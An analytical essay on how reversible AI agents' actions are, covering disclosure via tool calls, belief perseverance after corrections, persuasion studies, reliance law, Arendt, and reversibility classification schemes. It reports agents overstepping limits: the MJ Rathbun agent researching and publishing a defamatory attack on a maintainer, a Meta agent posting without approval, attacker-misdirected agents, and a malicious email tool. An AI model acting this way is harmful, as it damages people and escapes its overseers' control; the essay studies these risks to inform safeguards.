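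Restoring an agent can also cause a new disclosure. Wu and colleagues describe an agent whose checkpoint includes a list of current employees who may receive sensitive documents. If the software restores the checkpoint after one of them leaves the company, the agent uses the old list and sends the next document to a former employee. In the systems they reviewed, they found no general mechanism that rechecks such facts after a restoration.

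Solving the output commit problem ensures that the sender keeps a record of what it sent, but not that the message is correct. A computer can confirm within a fraction of a second that it has saved its state, and then send an email to the wrong address. Only a delay long enough for someone to notice the mistake would help, and the computer cannot determine how long that is.

### Disclosure in harmless-looking steps

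An agent can disclose information without using a tool meant for sending it. To open a web page, a program sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain almost any text. If the travel assistant reads a customer's file and then searches the web for "dialysis Lisbon 12 May" together with the customer's name, the search company receives a medical fact about an identifiable person. The search changes nothing in the firm's files, so a rule that requires approval only before changes would allow it.

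An assistant that reads a private file and then searches the web can disclose what it read, even though neither step is a disclosure alone. Reading the file keeps the information inside the firm, and a search reveals nothing private if the assistant knows nothing private. A program that judges each tool call separately can't detect the risk, because the same search would have been harmless before the assistant read the file. Some reading also sends information by itself. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) mentions read receipts, which tell a sender that someone has seen the message.

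The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested tracks the whole session. Once an agent has read data, the software requires approval before any call that could send data outside, unless the firm has listed every destination as safe. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs. In 29 of those runs, an attacker had misdirected the agent and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have paused the agent at that action in all 29. A simpler rule, requiring approval for changes but not for reading, would have done so in 18.

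All 11 additional cases came from treating web requests as possible leaks. When the researchers treated web requests as ordinary reading, the result fell back to 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the session rule would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, so the extra protection would have added only nine approval requests.

The 29 runs were selected, and all the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Pausing also doesn't prevent an action if the person then approves it. Each rule triggers about one and a half approval requests per run, and a person who approves that many may well approve a web address without reading to the end of it.

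### Two disclosures involving agents

In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a tool that agents used to send email, had been secretly copying every message to an address its developer controlled. Earlier versions had worked normally, but the developer then added a line of code that put a hidden recipient on each email. An agent that sent the right invoice to the right customer therefore also disclosed it to the developer, though neither the agent nor its user had made a mistake visible in the message.

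The developer withdrew the tool from the public site that distributed it, but this did not remove it from computers where people had already installed it. Postmark, the email company whose name the tool used without permission, told people to uninstall it, check their email records and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. Users could do little else. Replacing a password or key makes the stolen one useless, but it does not recover stolen invoices and private letters.

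A disclosure inside a company can be easier to contain. In March 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that an engineer at Meta had asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and so gave other engineers access for about two hours to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta placed the incident in one of its most serious categories and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

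Closing the access again was presumably simple. Meta also had advantages that the users of postmark-mcp lacked. The possible readers were its own employees, who have duties of confidentiality, and a large company can usually check who opened what. The agent sent no private data. It only posted advice, which a check on outgoing data would probably have let through.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

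AI developers face a similar decision when their models find a weakness in the encryption that others rely on. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said they had restricted access to such findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause the research, but the statement announced no pause.

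A withheld finding can still be published later, but publication can't be undone. An encryption method can be replaced, as a password can, but this takes far longer because organisations everywhere have to update their systems. Replacing it also doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored in the old encryption. These are good reasons not to publish the details of an attack before people have had time to switch.

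Keeping a weakness secret is less useful if somebody else is about to find it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser therefore favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. If a rival is a year behind, secrecy gains at most a year, and that year is useful only if the people who maintain the vulnerable systems know enough to start replacing them.

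## Effects on other people's beliefs and plans

A correction doesn't erase a false message, even though the chance to send one makes the message look easier to undo than the leak of a true but private fact. If the travel assistant wrongly tells a traveller that a flight is cancelled, the firm can write again to say that the flight will leave on time, but by then the traveller may have drawn other conclusions from the false notice or spent money because of it.

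### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Psychologists have met this problem in experiments that work only if the participants believe something false. Researchers end such experiments with a debriefing, in which they explain what was untrue. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether a debriefing returns people to their earlier beliefs. In two experiments, with 60 schoolgirls and 144 female students, they set an unfamiliar task, such as telling real suicide notes from invented ones, and told participants that they had succeeded or failed. Afterwards, they told participants that these results had been fixed in advance.

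The participants understood and accepted the explanation, but those who had been told they had succeeded still rated their ability higher than those who had been told they had failed. In the second experiment, observers who had watched both the task and the debriefing also kept their first impressions. A longer debriefing that described how discredited impressions tend to persist generally removed people's false beliefs about themselves.

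Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, measured how much of a belief survives when people learn that the evidence for it was made up. They gave 60 Stanford students the case histories of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Half the students read that the successful firefighter took risks and the unsuccessful one was cautious, and the other half read the reverse. Each student wrote a page explaining the connection between risk-taking and success. The researchers then told two thirds of the students that the histories were fictitious. Finally, all the students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option in a test. The table shows the average difference between those two estimates, in percentage points.

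| | Histories in which risk-taking led to success | Histories in which caution led to success |
|---|---|---|
| No debriefing | 51.8 | −14.2 |
| Debriefing | 36.0 | −1.3 |

Without a debriefing, the two groups were 66 points apart. After learning that the evidence was invented, they were still 37 points apart, more than half the original difference. On the study's two other measures, about 70% of the difference remained. Ten other students, who had read no histories, averaged 25.5, and neither debriefed group's average matched that.

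This probably happens because people can keep believing an explanation after the evidence that prompted it is withdrawn. Someone who has worked out why bold people make good firefighters still finds the explanation convincing after learning that the bold firefighter never existed. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, people form such explanations spontaneously, and asking them to explain the opposite claim weakens the effect. The traveller who received the false flight notice may likewise have decided that the airline is in financial trouble, and may still think so after the correction.

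Johnson and Seifert's *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* tests whether a discredited statement has more influence when it supplied the cause of an event than when the account merely mentioned it. In their best-known experiments, published in 1994, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Readers still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. Correcting the error immediately worked no better than correcting it later, but giving readers another cause for the fire helped much more. So a firm that corrects the false notice should also say how the mistake happened, for example that the assistant misread the flight number.

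### How much a correction achieves

Many corrections remove most of a false belief. *Unringing the bell* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to convince people that an event had happened when it hadn't. Belief in the event fell from 52% of participants before the debriefing to 6.8% immediately afterwards, and was 8% three days later. False memories were rarer and faded more slowly, from 13.8% to 11% and then 6%. *Debriefing works* reports a similar result one week after a study of fake news stories. Some people still remembered the false events but no longer believed in them, which is a good result in practice, though it doesn't return them to their original state.

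Corrections are less effective when people care about the subject. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* found that standard debriefings were especially likely to fail on partisan claims. The researchers returned participants' beliefs to where they started only by giving comprehensive corrections and then requiring people to affirm that the claims were false. They don't know whether those people sincerely changed their minds, or how long any change lasted.

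Researchers disagree about how well corrections of false scientific claims work on average. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their earlier meta-analysis of 74 reports with 60,861 participants, which found that attempts at correction were on average unsuccessful. The estimated effect was 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.43), so the data fit both no effect and a fairly useful one. They were replying to L. H. Butler and colleagues, who maintain that such corrections do work. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, rejects averages of this kind altogether, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies.

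The average matters little for the flight notice, because the traveller has no wish to believe in the cancellation and can check the airport's website, whereas a claim about microchips in vaccines may be part of someone's politics. An agent's false statement about a politician or a colleague would be much harder to correct than the flight notice. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out that there has been little research on whether debriefing removes false beliefs completely, even though researchers rely on it to make deception in experiments ethical.

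### Giving up a belief in logic

Even perfectly logical people may not return to their earlier beliefs when they give up a false one. Belief revision theory describes how such people should change their beliefs as information arrives or turns out to be wrong. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out its standard form in 1985. Expansion means adding a statement and everything that follows from it, and contraction means giving up a statement while keeping as much of the rest as possible.

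The statements "the flight is cancelled" and "there is a storm in Lisbon" are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose Ana has seen the forecast and believes there is a storm, but has no opinion about the flight. Ben hasn't seen the forecast and believes only that if the flight is cancelled, there must be a storm. The table shows which combinations each of them considers possible.

| Flight cancelled? | Storm? | Ana, before the notice | Ben, before the notice | Both, after the notice |
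|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Yes | No | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| No | Yes | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| No | No | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

Once they believe the notice, Ana and Ben have the same beliefs about these two matters. When the correction arrives, both have to consider again that the flight may not be cancelled. To return to their earlier beliefs, Ana should readmit only the third row, while Ben should readmit the third and fourth. A rule that uses only their present beliefs must give them the same result, so at least one of them ends up with different beliefs than before the notice. If both readmit only the third row, Ben still believes in a storm for which he no longer has any evidence.

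The overwritten hotel price raised the same problem. In the 1985 theory, people who give up a belief and then add it back recover all their original beliefs, although philosophers dispute whether this should always hold. The theory does not guarantee that people who add a belief and then give it up will recover their original beliefs.

Ben could solve the problem by remembering that he believed in the storm only because of the notice. Some reasoning programs record the justifications for each conclusion and withdraw the conclusion when none remain. Apparently, the students who explained the firefighters' success either hadn't kept such a record or had found new justifications in the meantime.

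Even if the traveller remembers the correction, a false cancellation notice changes how much they trust the firm. Suppose the airline cancels 2% of its flights, and the traveller thinks the firm's notices are right 99% of the time, whether or not a flight is cancelled. By Bayes' rule, the false notice raises the traveller's estimate of the probability of a cancellation from 2% to about 67%. A correction that the traveller trusts equally brings it back to 2%. But if the traveller then concludes that the firm's notices are right only 80% of the time, the next genuine cancellation notice will raise the estimate to only about 7.5%, and the traveller may set off for the airport anyway.

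### How long AI persuasion lasts

When an agent can answer objections and keep supplying arguments, the resulting beliefs are harder to predict than those produced by a single false notice. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), language models discussed British political issues with members of the public. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

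In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) followed up with 2,782 people, asking again about issues these participants had discussed with an AI system or a person five to ten months earlier. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

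These results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of what remained disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about a seventh was. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different models and issues. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a much smaller experiment with about 50 people, found no sign that changed moral judgements had faded after two weeks, though that is a short time by comparison.

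When a belief fades, the things people did while they held it are not undone. Hackenburg and Wagner's team also had Claude Opus 4.6 ask people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The conversations raised the average donation by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision about donating, but the charity still had the money from the earlier donations.

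Recipients can't be relied on to notice the error either. In the same research, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the other side had made things up. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

Deliberate correction can work very well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argue for a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started.

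For a false theory, that is better than restoring the original belief. But it also shows that a correction can overshoot, which would be harmful if the original belief had been reasonable. A manager who hears a false accusation against an employee and then a forceful rebuttal might become too confident that the employee has done nothing wrong. The researchers measured belief straight after the second conversation, so the result doesn't show how long the correction lasts. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) provides better evidence on that. Two months after discussing a misconception with an AI tutor, people still believed it less than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. By then, however, the tutor had no reliable advantage over reading a textbook.

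A correction may also have to begin before anyone knows the full truth. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studied Americans who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with a model within eleven days of each event reduced participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. A fixed list of known facts reduced it by only about 1 point. If this applies to agents' mistakes, a brief correction notice may be much less effective than a conversation in which people can raise their doubts.

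Changing one belief may also change others, though the evidence is mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, a second gunman was found near Trump. People who had discussed the first attempt with the model had roughly half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second. The Kirk experiment had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church, but participants scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. If these side effects are real, someone who corrects a false statement may also have to correct beliefs that weren't part of it.

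### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

On 11 February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. The agent had proposed a change to the code, and Shambaugh had closed the request because the project requires a person who understands the code to be involved in every contribution. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes how the agent searched for personal information about him, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact.

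Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a reply. He later estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly in places where someone had linked directly to its post. People who had read his account or the full discussion were less likely to side with the agent. Commenters aren't typical of all readers, and he didn't count systematically, but the pattern makes sense because a correction helps only the people who see it, and many who saw the attack had not seen the reply.

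Replies seem to work fairly well on the people who see them. In two experiments in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher’s Credibility?*, participants read that a researcher had been accused of misconduct and then that the researcher was innocent. Afterwards they viewed the researcher about as favourably as people who had never read the accusation, and in one comparison more favourably. Other experiments with retracted claims about people have had mixed results. Shambaugh wrote that his own effort to establish the true story had worked "for now", but that he had been unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents operated and had time to respond.

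The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that a reporter's AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and apologised. The retraction was vague, and some readers took it to mean that the whole story was false, so Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly why it had retracted the piece.

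The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online. After six days its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimated a 75% probability that the agent had acted without such an instruction, 20% that the operator had directed it, and 5% that a person had pretended to be an agent.

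Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, so that a public record would remain. Deleting everything would not have undone the attack, because copies and memories of it would have survived, and it would have removed the evidence for his side. He worried, among other things, that a future employer's AI system would find the attack and describe him as a prejudiced hypocrite, so the record may matter for years.

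### What people do in the meantime

People also base their plans on what they believe. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that plans are useful because people treat them as settled, and so can arrange other things around them and coordinate with others. For the same reason, a false message becomes harder to correct as the recipient adds details to a new plan based on it.

Suppose the traveller reads the false cancellation notice the evening before the flight. The table shows what the same correction would achieve at different times.

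| When the traveller reads the correction | What the traveller has done by then | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | Looked at other flights | Nothing of importance |
| After 1 hour | Bought a $400 ticket from another airline, with no refund | $400 |
| After 2 hours | Also given up the seat on the original flight | $400, and the seat if someone else has taken it |
| After 3 hours | Also told a sister, who has swapped shifts to meet the later plane | All of this, and the sister's free day |

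A correction sent after ten minutes reverses the mistake before it does any harm. After an hour, the correction is just as accurate and easy to send, but the traveller has already bought an unnecessary second ticket. American rules generally let passengers cancel a new booking for free within 24 hours only if they booked at least a week before departure, so the rules don't help here. After two hours, the correction may come too late for the traveller to board the original flight.

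In the formula for the loss from a delayed reversal, the travel firm's outage cost a steady amount per hour. The traveller's loss instead jumps with each commitment, and the firm can't see when these happen. A traveller who checks email only at bedtime may lose nothing, while one who acts immediately on a trusted message loses $400. An agent's mistakes therefore first hurt the people who rely most on its messages.

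Correcting a mistake quickly therefore helps more with plans than with beliefs. In the warehouse experiments, readers relied on the false information as much after an immediate correction as after a late one, but those readers had no purchases to make. The traveller can save the $400 only if the correction arrives within the first hour. A firm that discovers the mistake after 50 minutes should phone, because the traveller might not read an email until bedtime.

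### Reliance and change of position in law

Courts often decide who pays when one person acts on what another has said. In American contract law, a promise usually binds only if the other side gives something in return. Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of that law, makes an exception for reliance. A promise can bind the person who made it if they should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. Courts may limit the remedy, for example to what the other person lost by relying on the promise.

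In *Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co.* (1959), a company had promised a long-serving employee $200 a month for life whenever she chose to retire. She retired a year and a half later. After some years the company cut the payments to $100, and a Missouri court ordered it to keep its promise because she had given up her job in reliance on it. If the company had withdrawn the promise before she retired, it would probably not have had to pay.

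The false flight notice is a statement of fact, which courts usually treat under the rules on careless misstatements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare later. The airline didn't allow this, and another page on the same website gave the correct policy, but the customer didn't know that he needed to look for it when he bought the ticket. A tribunal in British Columbia held that he had no reason to check one part of the website against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages.

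By similar reasoning, the travel firm might well owe its customer the $400. The payment would compensate the customer but would not restore the seat or the sister's free day.

If an agent sends money to the wrong person, the recipient normally has to return it, but the law also considers whether the recipient has relied on it. In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, recognised a defence for recipients who have changed their position in good faith, so that it would be unfair to make them repay everything. American law has a similar defence.

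Suppose the travel assistant refunds $1,000 to a customer who was owed nothing. The customer believes the money is theirs and spends $300 of it on rent and $400 on a weekend away that they would not otherwise have taken. If the firm notices the next morning, before the customer has spent anything, it can recover the full $1,000. If it notices a month later, it can probably recover only $600. The rent doesn't reduce the amount, because the customer would have had to pay it anyway and is still $300 better off. A customer who had realised the refund was a mistake would owe the full $1,000 even after spending it.

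In *Philip Collins Ltd v Davis* (2000), Phil Collins's company had overpaid two members of his band for years. An English judge allowed the change-of-position defence for half of the overpayment, accepting that the two had gradually adapted their way of life to their income, even though they could not point to particular purchases. A payment can thus become partly irreversible through many small spending decisions that nobody recorded.

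The two doctrines place the loss on the party that made the mistake, to the extent that the other party reasonably relied on it. This gives whoever deploys an agent a financial reason to find its mistakes early. However, the doctrines only work when a court can put a monetary value on the loss and someone is willing to sue. Few travellers would sue over $400, and almost nobody would over a sister's free day.

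### Arendt on irreversibility and forgiveness

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that action was irreversible by nature. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she distinguished it from making things. A carpenter who has made a bad table can undo the work by taking the table apart. But someone who acts among other people starts a process that continues through their responses, and then through other people's responses to those. The person who began it cannot stop it by destroying anything, and could not have known at the start where it would lead.

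Arendt's distinction fits agents' work well because it depends on who is affected and not on the tool. This holds even though she was writing about human beings and software is not an actor in her sense. An edit to a price list that nobody has read is like the table. A flight notice becomes like an action once the traveller believes it, because the traveller, the other airline and the sister then make decisions of their own. But she seems too pessimistic about the first ten minutes, when a correction can still end the process before anyone else gets involved.

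Since nobody can undo such a process, Arendt proposed forgiveness as a way to live with it. Without forgiveness, she argued, people would remain bound for ever to the consequences of a single deed. Revenge continues the process, because each act of revenge invites another. Forgiveness ends the sequence and leaves both sides free to begin something new. Others must grant it, so nobody can forgive themselves. Arendt limited it to the ordinary wrongs that people do without knowing what they are doing, and excluded extreme crimes and deliberate evil.

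A false flight notice is well within those limits. If the traveller forgives the firm, they can do business again, and the employee who set up the assistant does not have to answer for the mistake indefinitely. Forgiveness restores the relationship that the mistake damaged. Compensation alone may not, since a traveller who receives $400 and stays angry will book elsewhere next time.

But forgiveness doesn't return the $400. A traveller who forgives the debt as well as the mistake bears the loss despite having done nothing wrong. The sister has her own reasons to be annoyed, and the traveller cannot forgive the firm on her behalf. A firm that called its agent's mistakes reversible because customers usually forgive them would be ignoring those customers' losses.

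Arendt's second remedy, for the unpredictability of action, was making and keeping promises. A firm can't know what people will do after reading its agent's messages, but it can promise in advance to pay for whatever they reasonably spend because of a false one. The traveller then carries less of the risk and has less to forgive.

It is harder to say whom Shambaugh could forgive. Arendt held that people forgive a deed for the sake of the person who did it. The agent wrote an apology, but its operator has since apparently switched it off, and forgiveness would not free it to do anything. Shambaugh could forgive the operator, even without knowing their name, for supervising the agent so carelessly. But the two had no earlier relationship to repair, and his forgiveness would not change the minds of strangers who had read the attack and believed it.

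## How reversible agents' actions have been found to be

Counting how many of an agent's actions are reversible requires classes to sort them into. Researchers proposed three such schemes in 2026. In April, Zhai and colleagues published four classes. In October, Kang and colleagues published the scores used by their program POLAR. In November, Waghmare and Sufi published five classes, R0 to R4.

### Three schemes side by side

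The last column of the table gives the sense of "reversible" that each row comes closest to.

| What recovery is available | Four classes (April) | R0 to R4, with the suggested policy (November) | POLAR's score for one step (October) | Nearest sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, since nothing changed | Idempotent: reading a file | R0: act alone | No score, because POLAR checks only calls that change something | Nothing to reverse |
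| Exact restoration | Reversible: creating a file | R1: act, then notify | The author's confidence in the undo step, up to 1, or 0 if a required condition fails | Reversible in principle |
| An accepted equivalent | Compensable: booking a ticket that allows cancellation for a fee | R2: ask, or stay within an approved budget | Confidence × (1 − share lost) | Reversible at acceptable cost |
| Recovery that needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Irreversible, if the cost is prohibitive | R3: ask each time | No level of its own | Perhaps reversible in principle, but not at acceptable cost |
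| None | Irreversible: deleting the only copy of some data | R4: never act alone | 0 | Not reversible |

None of the schemes tracks whether someone reverses an action before it does harm. Under the four classes, deleting a database is reversible if an exact backup exists, whether the firm restores it in five minutes or five days. Waghmare and Sufi partly allow for this by assigning to R3 any action that makes a service unavailable, even if recovery is straightforward.

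The schemes also cover only part of what "acceptable cost" means. They account for what recovery would require, but not for what would be lost by waiting or how likely the action is to be right.

The name "idempotent" could cause mistakes. Zhai and colleagues use it for actions that leave the world unchanged, but their formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Overwriting an old hotel price with "90" satisfies the formula but destroys the old price. A developer who used only the formula would put an overwrite in the safest class.

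POLAR scores a sequence by its weakest step, so three undo steps with scores of 1, 0.99 and 0.81 together score 0.81, just above the 0.80 threshold that Kang and colleagues used. One irreversible step brings the score to 0. This works well for finding a single irreversible step, but it doesn't add up smaller losses, so a sequence with five cancellation fees scores the same as a sequence with one.

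The scores depend on hand-chosen numbers, and the results can be sensitive to the threshold. Kang and colleagues examined 996 logged decisions for which POLAR had at least one candidate. In the airline tasks, 37% of decisions had a candidate that met the threshold of 0.80, but only 18% would have had one at 0.85. In another set of 979 plans that POLAR had approved, about a third relied on compensation and the rest on exact undo steps. A slightly stricter standard for acceptable substitutes could therefore change the measured share of reversible actions considerably.

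### A class is not a measure of severity

An irreversible action can do less harm than a reversible one. If the travel assistant emails a customer the address of a hotel, the email belongs in R4, because nobody can make the customer forget the address. If it cancels two hundred bookings that the airline will reinstate for a fixed fee, each cancellation could belong in R2, but the firm would much prefer an unnecessary email to the cancellations.

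Waghmare and Sufi say that their classes don't replace an assessment of severity, and their replay of recorded agent runs shows that the two can pick out different actions. In 29 of the runs, the researchers could identify the action that an attacker had caused. A rule that required approval only before severe actions would have paused 9 of those 29 actions. The rule that followed reversibility and tracked what the agent had read would have paused all 29, but it would also have required approval 1,904 times in harmless runs, compared with 1,087 for the severity rule.

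A firm could combine the two by letting the assistant send harmless emails on its own but having it ask a person before making a large batch of cancellations. The firm would have to judge severity separately for each kind of action, since neither the class nor the score includes it.

### The share of tool calls that appear irreversible

In February 2026, Anthropic published the largest count of irreversible actions by agents in real use. Its model Claude labelled a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public API. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible.

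The study also found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds because its staff found, when they checked Claude's labels, that Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. When Claude reported that nobody was involved, it was nearly always right.

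A share as small as 0.8% is easily distorted by labelling errors. Suppose the true share of irreversible calls is *t*, Claude recognises a fraction *s* of them, and it wrongly labels a fraction *f* of the other calls as irreversible. The reported share is then

*st* + *f*(1 − *t*)

If Claude correctly labels only half of the irreversible calls and mislabels none of the others, the true share of irreversible calls is 1.6%. If it correctly labels 90% of them and mislabels one in 200 of the others, the true share is only about 0.3%. Anthropic checked Claude's labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the customers' calls.

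Claude also had to judge each call on its own, so it could have missed disclosures that result from a combination of harmless-looking calls. Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, a large share of jobs can include one. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, about 8% of jobs with ten calls would contain at least one, as would about 55% of jobs with a hundred calls. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as answering customers, so the share of long jobs affected would be lower.

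Many of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic couldn't tell whether an agent was trading actual money or taking part in a test, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations. It also couldn't see what happened after a call. An email that appears to go to a customer might wait in a queue until an employee approves it. Both problems would put the number of irreversible real-world effects below 8,000.

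The mix of work affects the overall figure at least as much. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers generally keep earlier versions of their files. If all the irreversible calls had come from the other half, their share there would have been about 1.6%. Anthropic also sampled calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits files all day counts for much more than an agent that does a short job. If a coding agent made 990 reversible calls and a customer-service agent made ten calls, eight of them irreversible emails to customers, 0.8% of their combined calls would be irreversible, but the share would be zero for the coding agent and 80% for the customer-service agent.

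The figure covers one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expected agents to spread into riskier work. It is good evidence that most tool calls at that time were not obviously irreversible. The travel firm can't use it to predict how often its own assistant will do something the firm can't undo, because that depends on what the firm asks the assistant to do.

### The share of tools that are classed as irreversible

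Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of calls and got a much higher figure. Their registry lists 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting models to tools, and gives each tool a draft class.

| Draft class | Tools | Share of all 536 |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
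| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

More than a fifth of the tools are in R4, and so are more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. This is consistent with the 0.8%, because agents use some tools far more than others. Suppose the travel assistant has four tools, which read files, search them, edit them and send email. If it makes 124 other calls for every email it sends, email is a quarter of its tools but only 0.8% of its calls.

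The two studies also judged different things. The registry starts from the broadest effect a tool can have, so a tool that can delete any file gets a high class even if an agent only uses it on temporary files. Narrower rules can lower the class for particular inputs. In Anthropic's study, Claude could see the actual call and the text around it. The registry also contains many tools for outside services, while Anthropic's sample included a lot of programming.

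A count of tools helps in deciding what an agent should be able to do, since one call to a rarely used tool may cause a disaster, but it is a poor forecast of what the agent will do. Zhai and colleagues make the mistake of using it as a forecast. They define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and infer that an agent that takes *n* steps can expect at least (1 − ρ)*n* steps with an unavoidable cost of undoing them. An agent with all the tools in the registry, where ρ is about 0.68, would then take at least 320 such steps in every thousand. The inference fails if the agent uses its safer tools more often than the others, which most agents presumably do.

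The share of calls that need approval can also be high when agents do a different kind of work. In the harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, their session rule would have required approval before 22% of the 8,761 calls. Those calls included compensable and hard-to-recover actions as well as irreversible ones, and many of the tests involved changing customers' orders and bookings. An agent that mainly handles bookings may therefore need approval much more often than Anthropic's average.

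The labels that toolmakers supply can't replace a registry. Waghmare and Sufi found comparable labels for 481 of the tools and translated them into their own classes. The translated labels differed from the registry's classes for 118 tools. Ten tools that the registry puts in R4 were labeled as read-only. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether a person would have to approve the call. Using the toolmakers' labels instead of the registry would have removed the approval requirement for 20 of these tools and added one for the other 41.

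### Why the labels themselves are uncertain

The registry's classes are drafts, and Sufi disagreed with about half of those reviewed. The review covered 150 tools, chosen so that every class was well represented, and Sufi settled on a rating for 148 of them. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower.

This doesn't show that half of the registry is wrong. Sufi is one of its two authors, and he approved an AI system's proposed ratings for 139 of the tools in batches. Some of the proposals were wrong. For example, the AI system suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page, overlooking an option to save the results to a file. The review deliberately included all 31 R1 tools and all 18 R2 tools, where disagreement is perhaps most likely. To measure agreement properly, several people would need to rate the same tools without seeing each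 other's answers.

But the review tended to rate tools as less reversible than the draft did. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft put in R1, the class for actions that someone can undo exactly, yet the review put only two tools in that class. It put 65 in R4, compared with 34 in the draft. Actions first judged to be exactly reversible seem rarely to be judged that way after a closer look.

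Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to assumptions about who might observe a change, who can reverse it and whether a possible failure should count. Suppose the assistant edits the travel firm's price list, and the document program automatically emails everyone who follows the file. The assistant can restore the old price but can't recall the emails. The registry's convention is to ignore such incidental notifications and rate only the edit itself. A reviewer who counts them would rate the same edit irreversible. Both ratings describe the tool correctly, but they differ in which effects they count as part of the action.

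*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), another benchmark with a related difficulty, tests agents on simulated customer-service and IT work and separates two meanings of "irreversible". An action can be irreversible because the available tools cannot undo the damage, as with deletions and messages to outsiders. It can also be irreversible because nobody can undo the act itself, even if the tools might be able to restore the data. For example, one task requires an agent to stop until a board has approved a change to a company's systems. An agent that goes ahead may be able to change the setting back afterwards, but it has still bypassed the board. The benchmark's labels for tools and its labels for acts disagree in exactly these cases, and it keeps both sets.

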